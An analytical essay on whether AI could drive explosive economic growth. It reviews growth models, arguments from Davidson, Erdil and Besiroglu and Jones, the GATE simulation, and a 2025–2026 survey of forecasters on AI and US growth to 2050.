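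Before about 1880, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls this the ideas feedback loop. The loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output still improved people's lives, but it no longer made the population grow faster.

Kremer, an economist who studied population growth over the past million years, found some independent evidence for the loop. Five regions had little contact with one another for thousands of years before 1500, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. With five regions, the probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But as Davidson notes, Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals for farming, so population may not be the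 only cause.

Semi-endogenous growth models describe what happens after the loop breaks. "Endogenous" means that the model explains technological progress instead of assuming a rate for it, and "semi" means that lasting growth still depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. A simple version has two equations:

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−φ)

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), machines and buildings (K), and workers (L). R is the amount of research and θ is a constant. If φ is positive, ideas get harder to find, meaning that the same amount of research produces slower growth as technology improves.

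For technology to grow at a constant rate, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

growth rate of A = (λ/φ) · growth rate of R

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on estimates for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each 1 percent improvement in technology requires about 3.1 percent more research to keep growth going.

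Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. Technology then improves by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. Income per person grows faster, by 1.3/0.7, or about 1.8 percent, because people also invest in more machines as technology improves. If growth in the number of researchers falls to 1 percent, growth in income per person eventually falls to less than 0.5 percent.

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. With λ at 1 and φ at 3.1, its growth rate falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.4 percent after fifty years and less than 0.3 percent after a hundred.

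American history seems to contradict this account. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a fairly steady rate. Defenders of the model can answer that a rising share of the population went into research. That share cannot rise forever, so if they are right, growth will eventually slow unless something other than people can do the research.

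### When output can buy researchers

Now suppose machines can do all the work that people do, including research. Output can buy more machines, so the feedback loop works again with machines in place of people. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A · K^β

where K includes the machines that replace workers. β measures how much output rises with K when technology stays the same. If copying everything doubles output, β is 1.

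If output, machines and research all grow at the same rate, g, then technology grows at 0.32 · g and output grows at (0.32 + β) · g. Growth can now stay steady only if 0.32 + β is exactly 1, which would be an unlikely coincidence. If β is above 0.68, the sum is greater than 1, so a given percentage increase in everything that output can buy raises output by a larger percentage, and growth keeps accelerating. β is easily above 0.68 if copying everything doubles output.

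With the same figures and β at 1, technology improves by about 25 percent each time the stock of machines doubles on the accelerating path, because 2^0.32 is about 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as high. Each machine produces 25 percent more output to reinvest, so the growth rate also rises by a quarter.

This is slower than the acceleration in Roodman's historical fit, where multiplying output by 2.5 would raise growth by about two-thirds. The waiting time is 1/(ε · g), a formula from *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Here ε, the percentage by which growth rises when output rises by 1 percent, is about 0.24. The table gives the time until growth reaches 30 percent, ignoring wear and tear on the machines.

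| Growth when machines can do all the work | Years until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 120 |
| 5% | about 70 |
| 10% | 27 |
| 20% | 7 |

Feedback from research alone does not guarantee explosive growth this century. If growth were still 3 percent just after full automation, the feedback would take more than a hundred years to raise it to 30 percent. The forecast depends at least as much on how far growth jumps at the start of full automation as on the feedback that follows.

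Diminishing returns to research, a common objection to explosive growth, have a similar effect, and the condition already includes them. If research is half as productive as estimated, 0.32 becomes 0.16. Growth still explodes if β is 1, but it takes 48 years instead of 27 to rise from 10 to 30 percent.

### The price of a machine worker

How far growth jumps at the start depends on how cheaply output can buy new workers. Erdil and Besiroglu studied this with a model in which technology does not improve at all. They found that growth exceeds 30 percent if

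cost per machine worker ≤ s^(10/7) · $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If it saves 20 percent, the cost has to be below about $15,000. At a saving rate of 40 percent, about $40,000 is low enough.

They estimated the actual cost from how much computing a human brain does. A central estimate is 10^15 operations per second, which cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, the threshold for a saving rate of 20 percent. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000, and even an economy that invested everything could at best just reach the threshold. Computing costs were halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

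These figures leave out robots, and they assume that chips stay cheap when demand for them surges. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most about 100 million workers of this kind, fewer than the US labour force. The calculation makes a large jump in growth plausible once AI can do people's work, but a tenfold error in one very uncertain estimate would reverse the result.

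### Three accounts of future growth

Davidson sorts these arguments into three accounts. The steady-growth account, which Davidson calls the standard story, projects forward the trend of the past 150 years, when income per person in the leading economies grew by about 2 percent a year. It allows for growth slowing or rising to about 4 percent. The explosive account projects forward the acceleration in growth over the past 10,000 years. On the ignorance account, nobody should rule out another rise in growth, because growth has already risen a great deal for reasons that are not fully understood.

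Davidson gives the steady account more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and the explosive account more weight over longer periods. Growth theory qualifies both accounts. Davidson thinks there is a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. If so, slower population growth would slow growth per person. The explosive account fails for an economy run by people, because the feedback loop behind it has broken, but it could apply again if AI replaced them.

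Davidson sees a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time for explosive growth by 2100, and a chance of more than one in three that it then leads to such growth. Multiplying the two gives a probability of more than 10 percent, which is a lower bound and so compatible with the estimate of about 30 percent mentioned earlier. Davidson also sees at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will take about fifty years to double, which means growth of only 1.4 percent a year.

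The first part of this calculation is out of date because it relies on AI forecasts from 2021 and earlier, and AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected. If the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2100 is 90 percent, and the chance that such AI would make the whole economy grow that fast stays at one in three, the result is 30 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the second probability.

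### Tasks that resist automation

Jones considers growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. As in Baumol's account of services, spending shifts towards the things that people still produce slowly. Farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent, even though one farmer with a combine can harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades without speeding up economic growth.

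Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this argument. Suppose AI makes automated tasks practically free, a share f of tasks still needs people, and all the workers move to those tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the economy needs every task. The further it is below zero, the worse the bottleneck.

| Share of tasks that still need people | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
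|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |

Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade multiplies output by 13.8, so partial automation could produce such a decade if it covered about three-quarters of tasks within ten years and bottlenecks were only moderate. Studies of how well machines substitute for workers in the United States suggest that ρ is between −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies cover machines and workers in general, and the tasks that remain after AI has done everything else may be harder to do without.

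Jones and Davidson disagreed about the first row of the table. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50 percent, while Davidson found that it would quadruple income if ρ were −0.5. Neither calculation assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks, which is why Davidson's figure is lower than the 8 in the table. Davidson's version of the formula gives Jones's result only if ρ is about −1.7. Whether income rises by half or quadruples therefore depends on a modest difference in ρ, which nobody can measure for a future economy.

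Jones also argues that a task can remain a bottleneck after machines take it over. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and may make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, which often require experiments that take years. This argument is harder to answer than the claim that AI can't do the work, because it remains true however capable AI becomes. The usual reply is that AI would also speed up invention, but by how much depends on how much of their time researchers spend waiting for results from the physical world.

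### Physical limits and the speed of change

Land and energy are limited, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could use about a thousand times as much energy as they do now before matching the sunlight that hits the Earth, and could build on almost a hundred times as much land. Even if output needs land and energy in the same proportions as today, it could grow almost a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than eighteen years. These limits therefore restrict how long explosive growth could last, but they don't prevent it from starting.

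The time needed to rebuild the economy is a more serious obstacle. China grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, mostly by installing technology that already existed elsewhere. Jones notes that growing 30 percent a year for 25 years would make people roughly a thousand times as rich, and would require inventing and building replacements for most of today's equipment several times over.

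Davidson answers that a large rise in income would not need so many inventions. If everyone consumed as much as someone who spends $1 million a year today, average income would be about a hundred times as high. Jones doubts that AI would overcome the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that keep many countries poor, but accepts that 30 percent growth is more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained one. A limited period would still count as explosive growth, which requires only a single year above 30 percent.

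### Regulation and delay

Governments could also restrict AI, and people whose jobs or businesses are at risk would press them to. Jones expects resistance from doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions. Davidson replies that one region allowing full automation would be enough, because its economy would soon outgrow the others. Erdil and Besiroglu point to England, which tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got them out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

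These replies show that a permanent ban would be hard to maintain, but a delay could be enough to prevent explosive growth. If automation multiplies output by 100 over twenty years, growth averages 26 percent a year, but if the same increase takes fifty years, growth averages less than 10 percent a year.

Growth could still surge late in a slow transition, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. With ρ at −1, automating the first 10 percent of tasks raises output by only 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent automated quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that gradual automation would keep growth below 30 percent throughout. Their argument holds only if machines can do the last tasks.

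### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth were close, the economy might already show signs of it. When machines replace workers on a large scale, the share of income going to machine owners should rise, and growth should speed up. Davidson reports that in a 2021 paper, Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2018 survey, looked for signs of an approaching singularity and did not find them.

Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would begin within about twenty years of 2021, but not as evidence about the rest of the century. Even the shorter-term conclusion assumes that growth would speed up gradually. National statistics reflect technology only after companies have put it to use, so they would give little warning if AI went quickly from helping workers to replacing them. Repeating such tests every few years would be useful, because a long run of negative results during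 rapid progress in AI would support Jones's view of bottlenecks.

### Combining the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged most unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being decisive, though, there would be only a 39 percent chance that none was. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the chances like this, because several of the objections depend on the same bottlenecks and would succeed or fail together. They put the overall odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, a judgment that takes the arguments into account rather than the output of a model.

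### Simulating the whole process

*GATE* (2025) combines the separate calculations in a simulation model of the world economy, built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The first part calculates how much computing power, adjusted for improvements in software, comes from investment in chips and research. The second uses that computing power to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers to do them. The third calculates the resulting output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

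The model includes several of the obstacles that Jones and others describe, such as tasks that hold back the rest of the economy, the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy, and a fixed supply of land or other resources. Users can change the strength of each and see how growth responds.

Other assumptions affect the speed of growth in ways that are harder to adjust. In the basic version, an imaginary planner knows how AI will develop and invests for the benefit of everyone. Real investors face uncertainty and don't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems. Leaving out technological progress unrelated to AI also makes the model's growth too slow, while leaving out new tasks that AI can't yet do probably makes it too fast.

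A model like this can show that growth explodes under certain conditions, for example if AI can do nearly every task, machine workers are cheap and companies can build them quickly. It can also show which assumption matters most, and so what to measure next. But the probability that those conditions will hold has to come from outside the model. If a user runs it with a thousand different settings and growth explodes in 400 of them, the 40 percent depends on which settings the user chose.

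Davidson relies partly on a model of automation that Jones helped to develop, yet Jones considers growth of 30 percent very unlikely and Davidson gives it a probability of more than 10 percent. They agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how many tasks will be hard to automate and how quickly companies and governments can adapt. Neither theory nor 12,000 years of output data can settle those questions.

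## Surveys that ask about AI and growth directly

In the 2018 survey and the Resources for the Future survey, AI came up only if the economists raised it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about it directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered US growth up to 2050, including what growth would be if AI advanced slowly, moderately or rapidly.

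In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI outperforming humans at all tasks was 2047. The Clark Center asked its panel of leading economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would help productivity but were unsure how much.

### Who took part

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply advanced models and 25 studied AI policy at US think tanks. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, but those records come from geopolitical questions and are weak evidence of skill at forecasting growth twenty years ahead.

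Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 3 percent of those invited completed it. The economists who did were less senior than those who didn't. Twenty-six percent had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57 percent of everyone on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to senior economists and to those in North America. The correction lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

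### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030 in research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and it writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can, and robots load a dishwasher as quickly as most people.
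- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, AI agents manage companies as well as very good chief executives, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

The scenarios describe AI's abilities, not how widely people use them. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more. Respondents imagined a panel of experts meeting at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The average probabilities were as follows.

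| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Respondents also saw in the question text that a similar panel in June 2025 had, on average, expected 22 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The economists gave a lower number.

### The growth forecasts

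The survey asked for the average yearly growth of inflation-adjusted US GDP over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles twice, once overall and once assuming the rapid scenario. For the other two scenarios they gave only a median. The table shows the median answer in each group, in percent a year, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
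|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

The overall forecasts are higher than the baselines of government agencies and private forecasters, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. But they are close to recent US growth, which was 2.4 percent a year between 2020 and 2024. The economists' median forecast for the slow scenario is 2.0 percent in both periods, about the same as the medium-run baseline.

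In the rapid AI scenario, the median forecast of the economists and AI experts together is growth of 4.0 percent a year for 2045–2049. The US economy grew about that fast between 1951 and 1973, but the population was growing faster then than it is now, so growth per person would be higher than in the postwar boom. Based on the economists' forecasts alone, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. That is a large gain, but the US economy has grown by roughly as much since 2016.

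The economists' overall growth forecasts are consistent with their forecasts for each AI scenario. Weighting their medians for 2045–2049 (2.0 percent for slow progress, 2.8 for moderate and 3.5 for rapid) by the average probabilities of the scenarios gives 2.6 percent. If the economists became certain of the rapid scenario and changed nothing else, their forecast would rise by only about one percentage point, so doubts about whether AI will advance quickly explain only a small part of why the overall forecast is so ordinary.

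### The chance of very fast growth

Nobody in the survey gave a probability for growth above 30 percent, but the percentiles put limits on it. A five-year average gives a much tighter limit than a century-long one, because a single explosive year changes it so much. One year at 30 percent and four at 3.5 percent average 8.3 percent, which is above the economists' typical 90th percentile for 2045–2049, even with rapid AI. So unless a slump cancelled out the boom, the typical economist gave an explosive year in that period less than a 10 percent chance, assuming rapid AI. The typical economist gave the rapid scenario itself only a 14 percent chance.

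Some of the AI experts expected much faster growth. Assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of them gave a median forecast of at least 10 percent a year for 2045–2049, and a quarter gave a 90th percentile of about 16 percent or higher. Two years at 30 percent and three at 7 percent would average nearly 16 percent, so these respondents may have had explosive years in mind. But five steady years at 16 percent would give the same average, and we can't tell from the survey which they meant.

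The shape of the tail matters as much here as in the older surveys. If someone's median is 10 percent and their 90th percentile is 16 percent, a normal curve through those two points gives about a 0.001 percent chance that growth averages more than 30 percent, while a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a 0.6 percent chance.

Karger and colleagues also handled extreme answers in ways that make the survey less useful for estimating the chance of explosive growth. When they combined the answers into full distributions, they cut the distributions off at 10 percent growth so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. They also emailed experts to double-check any median forecast below −2 percent or above 30 percent, which would include forecasts of explosive growth, in case it was a typing error. Experts could keep their answers.

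These checks, along with others for inconsistent answers, made little difference to the medians. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2045–2049 with rapid AI fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, and the economists' stayed at 3.5 percent. The survey is therefore good evidence that typical respondents in all four groups did not expect explosive growth by 2050, but it can't show whether they gave it a 3 percent or a 0.03 percent chance.

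### The reasons respondents gave

The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists add that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

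Some economists thought rapid progress could also reduce growth, through mass exits from the workforce, social unrest, war or a loss of control over AI. This helps explain why the economists' 10th percentile for 2045–2049 is 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario, far below the median.

Delay is a strong reason to expect little effect on growth in 2029, but a weaker one for 2049, nearly twenty years after the rapid scenario's AI would exist. If AI took thirty years to raise productivity, as electricity did by one estimate, an economist who expected the rapid scenario in 2030 should expect the largest effects around 2060, after the last year the survey covers.

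Respondents may also have relied too much on the past. The survey displayed a chart of historical growth next to the question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have pulled the forecasts towards past growth rates. The superforecasters named historical trends as the main reason for their forecasts. Showing the chart to only a randomly chosen half of the respondents would have reduced its influence and shown how large its effect was.

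### Splitting up the disagreement

People can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI progress or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues give an example with two imaginary forecasters. The first sees a 40 percent chance of rapid AI progress and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise. The second sees a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent otherwise. Their overall forecasts are 4.4 and 2.8 percent. If both gave rapid progress a 25 percent chance, their forecasts would be 3.5 and 3.3 percent, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how likely rapid progress is.

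The real economists are very different. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, fitted a normal curve to each economist's percentiles, and split the total variance of the growth forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
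| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance arises because individual economists were very unsure of their own forecasts. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement among them about the effects of a given level of AI. AI experts disagree even more about those effects, and their disagreement accounts for 31 percent of the variance in their forecasts for 2045–2049.

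The last row is so small partly for a mathematical reason. It equals

(average growth with rapid AI − average growth otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities given to rapid AI

For 2025–2029, the published figures imply a gap of about one percentage point between the two averages. The economists' probabilities for rapid AI vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 8 points around an average of 14 percent. But because rapid AI adds only about one point to growth in these forecasts, even large disagreements about its likelihood barely change the overall forecast. If the gap were 10 points and everything else stayed the same, disagreement about AI's progress would contribute roughly twice as much variance as disagreement about its effects.

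The result follows from the economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would have a moderate effect on growth. It would not hold in a group that expected explosive growth from such AI, so it does not mean that the pace of AI progress is unimportant to growth.

Respondents who assumed the same scenario may also have disagreed about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could both assume the rapid scenario while imagining different robots or expecting AI to go far beyond the scenario's minimum. They think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the wording did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

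A larger problem with the forecasts for 2045–2049 is that the scenarios stop at 2030 and leave open what AI will be able to do in the following twenty years. Two economists may both assume slow progress to 2030, but one may expect AI to overtake people in 2035 while the other expects that never to happen. The calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The 19.4 percent attributed to disagreement about economics is therefore probably too high, and the 0.3 percent attributed to disagreement about AI too low.

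### Cunningham's review of published forecasts

Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against a conclusion by Tom Cunningham. After reviewing published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, he argued that the forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of such forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade.

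*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a companion list, gives the assumptions behind 14 forecasts. The forecasts near the bottom of the range are mostly about something like today's AI, while those near the top assume AI that can eventually do all work.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | Affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
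| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 points | Affects about 10 percent of current GDP, later 15 percent |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | total growth of about 18 percent | Does all tasks within twenty years |
| GATE, 2025 | total growth of about 30 percent by 2035 | Does most tasks within two decades |

The list seems to support Cunningham, but the details of the lowest forecast suggest that economics matters too. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists in the Resources for the Future survey, assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumes that automating a task saves 27 percent of its labour cost, and estimates that productivity will rise by at most 0.71 percent over the decade.

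If AI could do every task and companies used it for all of them, with the same saving on each, productivity would rise by about 15 percent over the decade, or 1.4 percent a year. That is still far below Korinek and Suh's 18 percent. The rest of the difference comes from how much each automated task saves and from letting the economy build ever more machine workers. The saving per task depends partly on how good AI becomes, but whether machine workers can multiply quickly enough to transform growth is mostly a question about economics.

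At a similar level of AI, the GATE simulation model produces much faster growth than the surveyed economists expect. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent at 50 to 70 percent automation. With the model's optional limits on investment switched on and workers unable to move to other tasks, growth was still 12 percent at 40 percent automation. The economists' median forecast is 3.5 percent for the survey's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most thinking and physical tasks.

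This gap is mostly about economics, but the people involved disagree less than it implies. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the following ten years.

Cunningham and the survey reach different answers largely because they compare different things. In published forecasts, each author chooses how capable AI will be, and that choice explains much of the range. The survey specifies AI's capabilities, at least up to 2030, and asks respondents to judge the effects. This is a better way to find out why people disagree, but the sample contains few people who expect explosive growth. The dispute over explosive growth involves both how capable AI will be and how it will affect the economy, and people would still disagree about the economic effects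 even if they agreed about the capabilities.

### A second survey in early 2026

Researchers repeated a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer questions about AI every month. These respondents gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than those in the main survey did. The median was 20 percent instead of 10 among economists, 23 percent instead of 15 among AI experts, and 15 percent instead of 10 among superforecasters.

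Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations may have sped up between the two surveys. That is possible, but the surveys also had different respondents. The June 2025 panel had already expected 22 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is close to the later figures, although the question was worded differently. The change in respondents may therefore explain more of the increase than the passage of time does.

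The growth forecasts changed less. The table compares the medians for 2045–2049, in percent a year.

| Group | Main survey, overall | February panel, overall | Main survey, rapid AI | February panel, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Computer scientists | – | 3.0 | – | 5.5 |

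Both surveys closed by early March 2026, so neither reflects AI's progress during the rest of the year. That progress should raise the probability respondents give the rapid scenario, but for most of them this alone would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to expected growth. A larger change would require them to revise their view of capable AI's effect on the economy, and new benchmark results don't directly measure that effect.

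### Comparison with the surveys that did not mention AI

At first sight, asking about AI seems to have made forecasts for ordinary growth slightly higher and much less certain. The 2018 survey had a mean forecast of 2.1 percent and an 80 percent range of 0.6 to 3.5 percent. The economists in the newer survey had a median forecast of 2.5 percent for 2045–2049 and an 80 percent range of 0.4 to 5.0 percent.

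Most of this difference arises because the older survey asked about world output per person, while the newer one asked about total US output, which also grows with the population. If the US population grows by 0.3 percent a year, total growth of 2.5 percent is about 2.2 percent per person.

The older survey also covered a 90-year average, in which booms and recessions nearly cancel, but they matter much more over five years. If the long-run volatility of US growth stays at its postwar level of 2.6 points, ordinary fluctuations alone would give average growth over five years a standard deviation of about 1.2 points and an 80 percent range of roughly 1.0 to 4.0 percent around a mean of 2.5. This matches the economists' range for 2025–2029, so the typical economist saw almost no extra uncertainty from AI before 2030.

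The range for 2045–2049 implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Removing ordinary fluctuations leaves about 1.4 points for uncertainty about underlying growth, compared with 1.1 points in the 2018 survey. With rapid AI, the figure is about 2.0 points. Mentioning AI may have made economists somewhat less certain, but the difference between the surveys could also be due to their different respondents or the roughly ten years between them.

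Davidson had suggested that economists might give explosive growth a higher probability if prompted to think about AI. The newer survey is the best test of this so far. Economists were paid to think for hours about machines that outperform people at most work, and their typical 90th percentile for growth was still 7 percent. Any increase that prompting caused in the upper tail of their forecasts was far too small to make explosive growth likely by 2050.

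### What a forecast for 2050 leaves open

The survey has no forecasts for 2030–2044 or for any year after 2049, so it would not cover a boom that lasted from 2032 to 2042 or one that started in 2055.

Davidson's estimate of a 30 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2027, implies about a 9 percent chance that it starts before 2050. As with the 2018 survey, a forecast that included this chance would have a 90th percentile about 60 percent further from the median than its 10th percentile. In the economists' typical overall forecast for 2045–2049, the 90th percentile is only about 20 percent further. A 5 percent chance of explosive growth would produce that much asymmetry, but so would a slightly lopsided forecast of ordinary growth with no chance of explosive growth.

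The typical economist's answers therefore fit a 30 percent chance by 2100 only if most of that chance falls after 2050. Some of the economists' reasons support that timing. If AI outperforms people at all tasks in 2047, the AI researchers' median date, and then takes thirty years to spread through the economy, its main effect on growth would come in the 2070s.
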